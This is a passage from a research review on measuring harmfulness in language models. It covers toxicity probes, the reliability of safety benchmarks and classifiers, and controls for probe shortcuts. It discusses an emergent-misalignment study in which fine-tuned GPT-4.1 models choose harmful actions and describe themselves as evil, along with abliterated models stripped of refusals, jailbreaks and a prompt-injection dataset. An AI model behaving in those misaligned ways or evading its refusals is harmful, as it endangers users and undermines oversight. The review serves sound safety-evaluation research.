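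Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma to prefer less toxic replies, using either a toxicity classifier or probes to choose between candidates. They then used the same classifier to score the model's replies to 100 new prompts. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11% with the classifier, 14% with one probe and 15% with ten. The differences between the three methods amount to a few replies from a single training run. The classifier may also have done better partly because it was used for both training and scoring.

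Most of these objections do not affect Wehner and Fritz's main question. New probes trained afterwards reached an AUROC of .926 when the model had been trained with one probe and .992 when it had been trained with ten, compared with .770 when it had been trained with the classifier. This suggests that training with probes did not teach the model to evade them, and the finding holds for whatever property the classifier detects. Wehner and Fritz present toxicity as a convenient test case. The objections would become a problem if someone used their probe to measure how toxic another model is.

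### From harmful replies to a misaligned model

Some researchers treat bad output as a sign that the model itself has gone wrong. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. They call this toxicity in their abstract, but they measured harmfulness, with GPT-4.1 rating replies from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (overtly harmful). The 320 prompts were meant to provoke abusive language, stereotypes or harmful advice, so the same scale covered three different kinds of behaviour.

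The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions. They also asked the models to choose between harmless and harmful actions, and to assess themselves on traits such as good or evil. The table gives average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Harmfulness of replies | Harmful choices | Self-assessment |
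|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong trivia answers** | .71 | .92 | .62 |
| **Insecure code** | .39 | .19 | .36 |
| **Wrong, then correct trivia answers** | .43 | .09 | .14 |
| **Insecure, then secure code** | .24 | .05 | .23 |

The untrained models averaged about .07 for harmfulness and never chose a harmful option. Across 15 models, harmfulness correlated .90 with harmful choices and .79 with self-assessment. This provides some convergent evidence, which is stronger than a harmfulness score alone. But the models come from one family, and any measures that changed sharply with the training would correlate highly.

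The second and third rows show why the harmfulness score can't be used as a measure of misalignment. The replies are about equally harmful, but the models trained on insecure code made twice as many harmful choices and rated themselves much worse. The score also reflects only a model's worst replies, because Vaugrante and colleagues generated ten replies to each prompt and kept the most harmful one. If a model gives a harmful reply one time in ten, 65% of such sets would contain at least one.

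A simpler explanation may also account for part of the result. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly may recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, say that it prefers to increase harm, and describe itself as evil because these are wrong answers. This would explain why the trivia models made harmful choices so much more often than the code models, which hadn't learned to answer wrongly. It wouldn't explain why the code models also got worse, so some broader change probably occurred. Asking the trivia models harmless questions with obvious answers, such as whether they are a computer program or a giraffe, would help show whether they favour harmful answers in particular or wrong answers in general.

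## Do safety benchmarks that share a harm category agree?

The harmfulness scores of the retrained GPT-4.1 models came from one set of prompts and one judge. Most published claims about a model's safety have a similar basis. A safety benchmark consists of a prompt set, such as a few hundred requests for help with fraud or malware, and a scorer, which is usually another language model told how to judge the replies. The result is typically the share of replies the scorer labels unsafe. If two benchmarks each have a category called "fraud", they should agree on which models are most likely to help with it.

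Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested whether benchmarks that share a harm category agree, using HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers, so one might expect a shared category to mean the same thing in each. The study used 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, six fine-tuned models (several specialised in areas such as finance) and three "abliterated" models, whose makers had removed most of their tendency to refuse.

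### Crossing prompts with scorers

The five scorers use different criteria. HarmEval's scorer flags any reply that raises an ethical concern, while JailbreakBench's scorer flags only replies with specific harmful details. StrongREJECT's score depends on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its reply was. HEx-PHI's scorer rates policy-violating compliance from 1 to 5, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell counted 4 or above as unsafe. ForbiddenQuestions' scorer flags any reply that gives some sort of answer.

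On replies to their own benchmark's prompts, HarmEval's scorer marked 57% unsafe and JailbreakBench's marked 20%. These figures alone can't show whether HarmEval's prompts draw more unsafe replies or its scorer is stricter. So the researchers applied all five scorers to the replies from all five prompt sets, giving 25 combinations. They generated each reply only once, so differences between scorers on the same prompt set can't come from variation in the models' replies.

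The ForbiddenQuestions scorer flagged 97.4% of replies to the benchmark's own prompts as unsafe. The other four scorers flagged 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same replies. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also flagged nearly all replies to the other prompt sets, so the high figure was due to the scorer, not the prompts. A scorer that flags almost every reply can't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of comparisons that require that distinction.

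To compare the two sources of disagreement, the researchers measured how much each model's unsafe rate varied between scorers on the same prompts, and between prompt sets with the same scorer. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. Scorers mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models (*p* = .05), and the researchers call the comparison suggestive. It also can't separate the effects of the judge model, its instructions and the threshold, because all three changed together.

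Scorers disagreed most about replies to HarmEval's prompts and least about replies to StrongREJECT's. HarmEval kept only prompts with high Perspective scores, a filter that favours nasty wording. StrongREJECT's prompts ask for specific facts that a scorer can easily look for.

Differences in severity needn't matter if all the scorers rank the models in the same order. The rankings were consistent at the extremes, where Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. But one finance model's rank varied by nine places out of a possible twelve between scorers, and the ranks of two other specialised models varied by six. These models may have had such similar unsafe rates that small differences reordered them. Still, benchmarks are less reliable for choosing between two finance models than for choosing between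 Gemma and an abliterated model, even though people need more help with the first choice.

### Agreement by harm category

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then built a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with harm categories as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. To calculate the convergent correlation for fraud, they ranked the models by how often they gave unsafe replies to one benchmark's fraud prompts, did the same with another benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They averaged the result over all pairs of benchmarks that have a fraud category. For the discriminant correlation, they compared the fraud ranking with the rankings for other categories, such as malware and privacy, within each benchmark, then pooled the results.

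A category passes if its convergent correlation is higher than its discriminant correlation. Fraud, for example, passes if fraud results from different benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other than with results for other harms in the same benchmark.

| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud and deception** | .842 | .813 | +.029 |
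| **Adult content** | .849 | .843 | +.006 |
| **Physical harm** | .803 | .797 | +.006 |
| **Economic harm** | .812 | .809 | +.003 |
| **Illegal activity** | .778 | .804 | −.026 |
| **Malware** | .782 | .809 | −.027 |
| **Financial advice** | .630 | .659 | −.029 |
| **Hate, harassment and violence** | .387 | .719 | −.332 |
| **Political campaigning** | .372 | .759 | −.387 |
| **Privacy** | .290 | .685 | −.395 |

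Four categories pass, three narrowly fail and three fail badly. The researchers suggest that benchmarks agree more about concrete harms because it is easier to say what counts as help with a scam than what counts as a breach of privacy. They read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most, and these fit that account. Some ask how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only instructions that someone could follow. On race or politics, a model may refuse but add an explanation, which a scorer with a broad definition of ethical concern may flag.

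### Ten harms or one willingness to comply?

The four passes are weak evidence that the categories are distinct. Their margins run from .003 to .029, and their discriminant correlations are all about .8, so ranking models by their replies about fraud gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their replies about other harms. Perhaps the models differ mainly in how readily they comply with harmful requests of any kind. A model that rarely refuses will help with fraud, malware and adult content alike. This general difference would then raise the correlations, as the number of attacks did in the example of the eight children.

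Suppose, as this explanation implies, that every score reflects general willingness plus unrelated noise, and let *λ* be the correlation between a score and that willingness. The correlation between any two scores is then the product of their *λ*s. If *λ* is about .89 for most categories, their scores will correlate at about .80 (.89 × .89), whether or not they share a category or a benchmark. The two columns in the table should therefore be nearly equal, with small differences in both directions, as they are in the first six rows.

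In the last three categories, benchmarks agree less than predicted. Privacy correlates .685 with other categories, so its *λ* should be about .685/.89, or .77. Two benchmarks' privacy scores should then correlate at .77 × .77, or .59, but they correlate at .290. The same calculation predicts .72 for political campaigning and .65 for hate, harassment and violence, but the actual correlations are .372 and .387. The calculation is rough because it treats averages of rank correlations as exact. But the gaps are large enough to suggest that something specific to each benchmark, such as its scorer or its definition of privacy, also affects these scores.

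Financial advice fails the official criterion but does better by this calculation. General willingness predicts a convergent correlation of about .54, and the observed correlation is .630. For fraud, which passes the official criterion, the predicted correlation is .83 and the observed one is .842. Financial advice may therefore be slightly more distinct than fraud. A model could plausibly refuse to recommend shares for reasons that have little to do with whether it would help a fraudster.

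It would help to correlate one benchmark's fraud ranking with another's malware ranking, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell don't report any comparison of different categories across benchmarks. If the correlation were about .84, as it is for two fraud rankings, knowing that both rankings measured fraud would not help predict one from the other. If it were .60, fraud would be a distinct construct, and the high correlations within each benchmark would come mostly from shared methods.

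### What 13 models and a shared name can show

With 13 independent models, a single correlation of .84 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .54 to .95. Averaging over pairs of benchmarks narrows this interval less than it would if each pair used different models. Some of the models are also modified versions of others, so they aren't fully independent. Differences of .003 or .029 are therefore too small to interpret. The three large failures are more credible, though the interval for a single correlation of .29 would be about −.31 to .73.

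In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show how correlations between benchmarks can mislead when few models are tested. They compared models' scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with software tools, with how often the models correctly recognised harmless records in another benchmark. The correlation was −.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between caution and good judgement, but +.02 across 18. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 gave a correlation of at least .5, positive or negative.

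The choice of models also raises the correlations in the table. If two abliterated models always took the first two places and Gemma always came last, the expected correlation between two rankings would be about .54 even if the orders of the other ten models were unrelated. A sample of only ordinary chat models would probably show lower correlations throughout the table. The convergent correlations for privacy, politics and hate are well below .54, so the benchmarks may not agree even about the extreme models in these categories.

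Three of the five benchmarks, HarmEval, HEx-PHI and StrongREJECT, use the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, so part of their agreement may come from how that model scores responses.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe their analysis as exploratory because they matched categories by name. One benchmark could fill "hate, harassment and violence" mainly with requests for slurs and another mainly with threats. A low correlation would then be a case of the jingle fallacy, and each benchmark might still measure its own version of the category well. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine safety datasets, found similar violations under different names, and reports that mapping the labels directly onto a shared list "introduces mismatch and noise". Three models relabelled the conversations. Only unanimous labels were accepted, and disputed cases went to human annotators. Relabelling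 the five benchmarks' prompts in this way and recalculating the correlations would show how much of the disagreement about privacy comes from using the same name for different kinds of prompts.

The results show that a privacy score from one of these benchmarks can't substitute for a privacy score from another, but they can't show that fraud is a separate construct from malware.

### Is the general trait just capability?

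If one trait explains most of the agreement, it might be general ability rather than willingness to comply. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with model capability. They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score accounted for 71% of that variation. They then correlated it with scores on the safety benchmarks, arranged so that higher meant safer.

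| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| **ETHICS (moral judgements)** | .82 |
| **TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions)** | .81 |
| **BBQ (social bias), questions with enough information to answer** | .77 |
| **BBQ, questions without enough information** | −.37 |
| **Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak** | −.28 to −.43 |
| **Avoiding sycophancy** | −.67 |

Ren and colleagues describe some safety measures as a jangle for capability, meaning that they measure capability under another name, and warn that a company could present a more capable model as a safer one. But a high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a particular benchmark has this problem. Developers often give newer models both more computing power and more safety training, so a real safety property could improve alongside capability.

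Capability is unlikely to explain the high correlations in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's table, mainly because more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The abliterated models also suggest this, because removing refusals should change what a model is willing to do much more than what it knows.

To follow up, Wang and colleagues compared models' scores on AgentHarm, which tests them as agents, with their resistance to jailbreaks in ordinary conversation. After adjustment for scores on two knowledge tests, the correlation among 19 models was .72 (interval .17 to .97). This is some evidence that willingness to comply carries over from conversation to action, and that knowledge doesn't explain it. But AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a model that is bad at using tools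 can look safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, had the best safety score of the 18 that completed all three main benchmarks. Knowledge tests don't measure skill with tools, so the adjustment can't fully correct for this.

They also found that a correlation with capability can depend on the scoring rule. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. The official F1 score correlated 0.76 with one of the knowledge tests, but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised correlated only 0.16. A program that answers "unsafe" every time gets an F1 score of 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 models scored.

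### Agreement across a wider range of benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that safety benchmarks for the same concept often agree poorly. They tested 53 models and kept 48 of 56 benchmarks after removing those with unreliable rankings. Correlations between benchmarks for the same concept, whether refusal, unsafe-content detection or bias, varied widely and were often near or below zero.

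Sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a concept did. In Desai and colleagues' regression on pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the coefficient was .275 for a shared format and .138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks judged by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to .526 and the concept coefficient disappeared. On bias benchmarks, too, a model's rank for gender bias agreed better with its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark than with its rank for gender bias on another. A shared format may also explain why Khan and Hadfield-Menell found much higher agreement, since their five benchmarks all collect free-text replies and use a language model to judge them.

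Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. This fits the idea of a general willingness to comply, which would affect both. When Desai and colleagues analysed individual questions, two traits predicted the answers to these benchmarks better than one. That doesn't rule out a general willingness to comply, because their one-trait model can't represent a trait that improves one score while worsening the other. They reversed the scoring to avoid this problem when comparing benchmarks for privacy and unsafe behaviour, but don't mention doing so here. They also didn't control for general ability before comparing concepts, which may have raised some of the correlations.

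Differences between benchmarks make an overall safety score hard to justify. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal, both directly and inside three kinds of software that split up or review the work. One way to measure whether a model's average score would hold up on other benchmarks and in other software is the generalizability coefficient,

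*G* = *V*/(*V* + *E*),

where *V* is the variance due to stable differences between models and *E* is the variance due to the particular benchmarks and software. *G* was .251, so *E* was about three times as large as *V*. Most of the instability arose because models that did well on one benchmark did badly on another. By Gringras's estimate, 12 benchmarks and eight kinds of software would raise *G* only to .51.

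Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this work as finding "near-zero" generalizability, a stronger claim than the latest figures support. The 95% interval for *G* is wide, from 0 to .879, because only five models had complete data. The four benchmarks also measure different properties, and there is no reason to expect a model that avoids stereotypes to avoid flattery too. The result is a good reason not to average the four scores, but it provides little evidence about whether two measures of the same property agree.

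Gringras gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without options, the measured safety rate was 5 points higher for bias, 6 for truthfulness and 20 for sycophancy. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so it's unclear how much the models' behaviour changed.

### Do safety classifiers agree?

Safety classifiers also disagree about individual texts. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three of them on answers from models that consult retrieved documents. Llama Guard flagged 14% of answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard, another open classifier, 20%. Kappa was .66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and .47 or .48 for the other pairs. These figures imply that, of the answers flagged by Llama Guard or WildGuard, only about 56% were flagged by both. For Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the share was about 38%. The three classifiers flagged similar proportions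 of answers overall, but they differed in which subcategories of harm they were more sensitive to.

WildGuard's verdicts also agreed with a measure of the answers' factual accuracy (kappa = .67), as closely as with any other safety classifier. An accurate answer to a dangerous question may well be harmful, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but agreement between classifiers could partly reflect whether a model answered the question at all.

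Agreement also seems to depend on the category. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge requests about violence and related crimes, and requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas such as finance. All six judges called fewer than 10% of the violent requests safe, while Llama Guard called 29% safe. For the regulated requests, the share that judges called safe ranged from 13% to 81%. Gemma called the fewest safe and put most of them in a middle category for requests with both good and bad uses.

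The judges disagreed about replies to the regulated requests too. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of them unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the replies, gave them all the same safety verdict. Raw agreement could be misleadingly high. Command A's verdicts on translations of the same reply matched 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only .09, because it gave nearly every reply the same verdict.

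Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that language models judge overt harm more reliably than regulated advice. The replies they used don't test this fairly, because GPT-4o-mini refused most of the violent requests. Recognising a refusal is easier than deciding whether financial advice is safe, so the judges might have been less consistent if GPT-4o-mini had answered the violent requests in detail.

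Classifiers disagree even within a single category. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built nearly a million hateful sentences by inserting the names of 125 groups into the same hostile phrases. Average scores from seven moderation systems ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The range is partly due to the scores measuring different things, since some systems report a confidence and others a rating, and Perspective measures toxicity rather than hate.

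Mistral's service gave almost the same average score to sentences about Christians (0.970) and about "woke people" (0.943), while OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.814 and 0.417. A difference in overall severity wouldn't produce this pattern, although Mistral's scores were so high that they had little room to vary. OpenAI's scores are consistent with a definition of hate speech that requires a protected characteristic such as religion, and Mistral's with one that covers any group. Across the seven systems, scores varied least for sexual orientation, gender and race, and most for education and interest groups such as animal rights activists, where it is less clear that an insult counts as hate speech.

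## Does a probe read the harm or the way its examples were written?

Researchers can notice when two safety classifiers disagree about a text, but a faulty probe may go unnoticed because they usually test it on held-out examples from the same dataset as its training examples. The two sets share authors, subjects and layout, so if an incidental difference in writing separates harmful from harmless examples in training, it will also separate them in the test.

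Even a punctuation mark can go a long way. Suppose 90% of the harmful examples end in a question mark and only 20% of the harmless ones do. If a detector merely checks for a feature, its AUROC is

0.5 + (*p* − *q*)/2,

where *p* is the share of harmful examples with the feature and *q* the share of harmless ones. Checking for question marks therefore gives 0.85. With a few words like "steal" and a difference in average length, the AUROC could easily approach 1. The corpora that researchers used to find "aggression neurons" differed in several such ways at once. Several controls can expose these shortcuts, but each catches only some of them.

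### Counting words

The easiest control to run is a bag-of-words classifier, which needs no language model. It records which words or short phrases a text contains and ignores how they fit together. If it separates the two sets about as well as a probe does, the probe's score is not evidence that the model represents harm.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which just combines the probabilities of individual words or phrases. They used pairs of public datasets, one of malicious prompts and one of ordinary prompts. The probes classified over 98% of held-out prompts correctly, while the naive Bayes classifier usually exceeded 95% and never fell below 84%.

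The problem is widespread. Wu and Wei (2026) examined 26 public safety datasets in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. Fourteen allowed a bag-of-words test, which gave AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00. On half of those 14, a probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 after training on 32 examples.

If a bag-of-words classifier scores high on a dataset, that dataset can't be used to tell whether a probe responds to harm or to vocabulary. Some vocabulary is real evidence of harm. The word "bomb" makes a request more likely to be dangerous, and a good detector should use it. A low score makes it less likely that the probe relies on vocabulary, but the probe could still rely on length or punctuation, which the bag-of-words classifier usually ignores.

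### Shuffled labels

A linear probe often has more weights than training texts, in which case it can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the labels and refitting the probe, whose AUROC on held-out texts should then be close to 0.5. With 150 held-out texts in each class, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.03, so an AUROC of 0.55 would be unremarkable, but 0.70 would suggest a problem.

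The most likely cause of such a result is that copies of the same text appear in both the training and test data. Researchers can detect this only if they give every copy the same random label. Duplication is a real risk when a program generates texts from templates. Wu and Wei excluded a sycophancy dataset that used a single template and had 53.6% label leakage between training and test.

Shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe relies on vocabulary or format instead of harm. It breaks the link between labels and question marks as thoroughly as the link between labels and harm, so a probe that relies entirely on question marks will pass the test.

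### A model that has learned nothing

Another control replaces the language model with an untrained copy, whose weights are random. This copy can't represent harm, but its activations still carry information about which words a text contains. Each token starts as a random vector, and long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. With 4,096 entries, the cosine between two of them typically differs from zero by only about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A probe can therefore easily learn to respond to "poison" and not to "recipe". The later layers scramble these vectors, but the words can still be recovered.

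In a 2026 report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace used this control while studying how harmfulness directions develop during training. They took 39 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, starting before the first training step. Their harmful prompts came from seven categories of BeaverTails, a public safety dataset: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

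For each category and checkpoint, they averaged the layer-15 activations for up to 1,000 harmful prompts and for an equal number of harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe. They then tested it on about 150 held-out prompts of each kind. For all seven categories, the AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher near the start of training and stayed close to the maximum. A model can therefore score well on this test before it has learned English.

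Maruyama and Pace next had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words, keeping their meaning. At early checkpoints, the AUROC for some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but for violence and privacy it stayed close to 1 even in the untrained model. Some superficial cue must have survived the rewriting. For instance, a request for someone's home address may need some of the same words however it is phrased.

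The untrained model is also a useful baseline for comparing categories. Its directions for drugs, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence were already close together, while the privacy direction was farther from them. A similar pattern persisted to the end of training. Since the untrained model has no concept of crime, at least part of this pattern must come from the wording of the prompts or from every direction starting from the same harmless set.

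Maruyama and Pace also tested whether the directions affect behaviour, by adding them to or subtracting them from the activations of the finished model. Without this intervention, the model refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its output incoherent or failed to control refusal reliably. Those from about 100,000 steps onwards had more predictable effects. Adding one could raise the refusal rate to nearly 100%, but subtracting one lowered it only modestly.

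The later directions evidently affect something that the finished model uses. But the failure of the early ones doesn't show that they measured only vocabulary. A model's internal coding changes during training, so a direction that was meaningful at an early checkpoint could be meaningless in the finished model. Refusal is also an imperfect stand-in for harmfulness, as Maruyama and Pace point out.

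If a probe does much better on a trained model than on an untrained one, it is using something the model has learned, but that could still be a topic rather than harm. For example, a trained model may group murder, burglary and fraud together as crime. A probe that responds to crime would beat the untrained baseline on BeaverTails, but it would also flag newspaper articles about crime.

### Harmless twins

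Researchers can separate harm from topic and phrasing by writing a harmless version of each harmful text. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original malicious prompts and ordinary instructions, then tested the probes on the harmless versions.

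The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the harmless twins, flagging most of the requests about topics such as bread. Since the twins no longer contained the dangerous words, this suggests that the probes were responding to how the prompts were phrased. The probes also responded to vocabulary, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

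When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless twins to remove their original phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that phrasing drives the scores. Paraphrasing the harmful originals too would have made the test more convincing. Phrasing would clearly have outweighed content if the probes had then classified the originals as harmless, but content must have mattered too if the probes had still classified them as harmful.

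The failure on twins isn't surprising, given the training data. Both "bomb" and "How to make a" occurred mainly in the harmful examples, so the probes had no way to learn which one mattered. A probe trained on both members of each pair would have had to learn this.

Maruyama and Pace used the same twins but got a more encouraging result. They measured how well the BeaverTails directions ranked malicious prompts above their twins. The AUROC was roughly 0.5 to 0.7 in the untrained model and generally rose during training. The two findings are compatible because a probe that scores a request about bread at 0.8 and one about a bomb at 0.9 ranks them correctly but flags both at a threshold of 0.5. The trained model's directions therefore seem to carry some information about content, mixed with a lot about phrasing.

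The AUROC was again high at early checkpoints with the paraphrased twins. Only the harmless prompts had been paraphrased, so they now differed from the harmful ones in style as well as content. Changing only one class of prompts to remove a shortcut can easily create another.

### Other people's datasets

Testing a probe on data that somebody else compiled prevents it from relying on one person's habits in compiling examples. Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using Alpaca and one of two malicious datasets, then tested them on datasets not used for training. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the probes classified correctly, from the worst model to the best.

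| Malicious training data | Held-out prompts, same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BeaverTails** | 99–100 | 79–88 | 11–31 | 12–43 |
| **ForbiddenQuestions** | 99 | 89–95 | 0–8 | 0–15 |

These figures could exaggerate the failure, because accuracy on a set of only harmful prompts depends heavily on the threshold. A probe that scored all the new prompts lower than the old ones could miss most of the harmful ones and still rank them above the harmless ones. But a badly placed threshold is unlikely to fully explain the failure, because in six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones.

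The result didn't depend much on which layer was probed. For three models, Wang and colleagues compared the first, middle and last layers, using BeaverTails for training and AdvBench for testing. Accuracy was at least 94% on the original data and at most 46% on AdvBench. The first layer has done very little processing, so its accuracy of 94% to 98% on the original data is another sign that the task was too easy.

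When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly to classify prompts, each model got at least 96.5% right on both HarmBench and AdvBench, and nearly all right on the harmless datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. They may be right, but they don't report asking the models to classify the twins, and a model that relied on alarming words could also have done well on the other datasets.

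A probe may also fail on a new dataset because the dataset's compilers meant something different by "harmful". Khan and Hadfield-Menell, for example, found low agreement between benchmarks about privacy, though they compared behaviour rather than activations. Success is easier to interpret if the datasets are independent. Many harmful prompts are reused across collections, so researchers need to check for shared texts.

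### Pairs built for training

If ordinary datasets allow too many shortcuts, the obvious remedy is to train on closely matched pairs. Wu and Wei built six datasets of such pairs, each with up to a million labelled training examples.

| Dataset | What both members of a pair share | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | Subject and sentence template | Whether the stated fact is true |
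| **Sycophancy** | The user's phrasing and the assistant's agreement | Whether the user's claim is false |
| **Policy violation** | The content under review | Whether the policy clause shown applies to it |
| **General harm** | As many words as the writer could keep | Whether the request is harmful |
| **Jailbreak** | Text or encoding meant to get round a refusal | Whether the request inside is harmful |
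| **Prompt injection** | An email, web page or other document | Whether the request inside is harmful |

The truth dataset shows how carefully one can separate a label from the wording of its examples. It pairs the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, for example, with a false one that he served in the Marine Corps. Each wrong answer is the right answer for someone else, so "Marine Corps" doesn't by itself indicate a falsehood. The test data also uses different relations from the training data, so a probe might be trained on statements about military service and birthplaces and then tested on statements about marriages.

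Wording was harder to control in the examples of general harm. Claude rewrote many thousands of malicious requests as a real person might type them, and wrote a harmless twin for each. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer makes passable twenty pound notes at home, and the harmless one is about stage money. While Claude wrote, a program counted the words that kept appearing on only one side, and Claude had to use them on the other side in later pairs. Even so, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 13,896. Further editing reduced the difference to 7,377.

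That is a small imbalance among 522,671 pairs. By the formula for a single feature, checking for "never" would give an AUROC of only 0.507. Many small imbalances could still add up, and some of the filters introduced new ones by barring words such as "fake", "hack" or "steal" from harmful requests and phrases such as "without getting caught" from harmless ones. The median pair also differs by seven words, so the pairs are less minimal than the name suggests. In one, a demand for a chant mocking liberal men becomes a question about the liberal record on housing.

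Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families. On truth, every model in the Qwen2.5 family gave a probe close to chance when there were few labels, whereas many public datasets allowed high scores from 32. With a million labels, the error (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 0.056 for the largest, with 72 billion. It approximately followed

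*E* = 0.15 × *N*^(−0.22),

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size of the model therefore cut the error by about 14%. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The smallest took about 8,200 to get halfway from chance to its best performance, but the largest took only 240.

The other five datasets showed similar declines, with different slopes, and a simpler probe gave the same pattern. In the Olmo 3 models, the error also fell as pretraining went on. This differs from the BeaverTails result, where a model with random weights already did well. If better models give better probes, the probes are probably using something the models have learned. The evidence isn't conclusive, because larger models also give a probe more activations to work with.

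Wu and Wei tested each probe on held-out pairs from its own dataset, so their results don't show whether the general-harm probe would work on requests that Claude didn't write. Matching can also change what a label measures. In the sycophancy dataset, the assistant always agrees with the user and only the truth of the claim varies, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting false claims without using the assistant's reply. To isolate sycophancy, the dataset would also need examples in which the assistant corrects the user.

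Similarly, both prompts in every pair of the jailbreak dataset contain a jailbreak. Wu and Wei explain that the probe trained on it learns to detect harmful requests inside jailbreaks, not jailbreaks themselves. Reusing the probe as a "jailbreak detector" because of its name would commit the jingle fallacy.

The policy violation dataset provides the best evidence on whether a probe can distinguish between harm categories. In one pair, the same reply helps someone hack into an ex-partner's account, but one example includes the clause on cybercrime and the other the clause on physical harm. The reply is equally harmful in both, so a probe that responds only to general harm would score at chance. This dataset also benefited least from larger models. In three of the five model families, doubling a model's size reduced the error by only about 3% to 5%. Wu and Wei suggest that its labels, which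 mix human votes and automated judgements, are noisier than those of the other datasets.

### Adding the word "not"

Negation can reverse a sentence's meaning while keeping nearly all of its words. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) uses negation to test probes on 16 models. Some of its pairs contrast a harmful statement with an independent safe one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Others differ only by a "not". The word occurs in 52.8% of the harmful statements in the negation dataset and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a classifier that only checked for "not" would have an AUROC of only about 0.53.

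Their probe uses a method called contrast-consistent search, which doesn't need harm labels for training. It works in three steps.

1. The researcher adds "Yes" to one copy of each statement and "No" to another, and records the model's activations for both.
2. The probe gives each copy a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the two scores to add up to 1 and the lower one to be close to 0.
3. The average of the "Yes" score and one minus the "No" score then serves as the model's supposed belief in the statement.

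Sadiekh and colleagues check whether these beliefs are consistent across a pair. Their contradiction index is

*CI* = *s*₁*h*₁ + *s*₀*h*₀,

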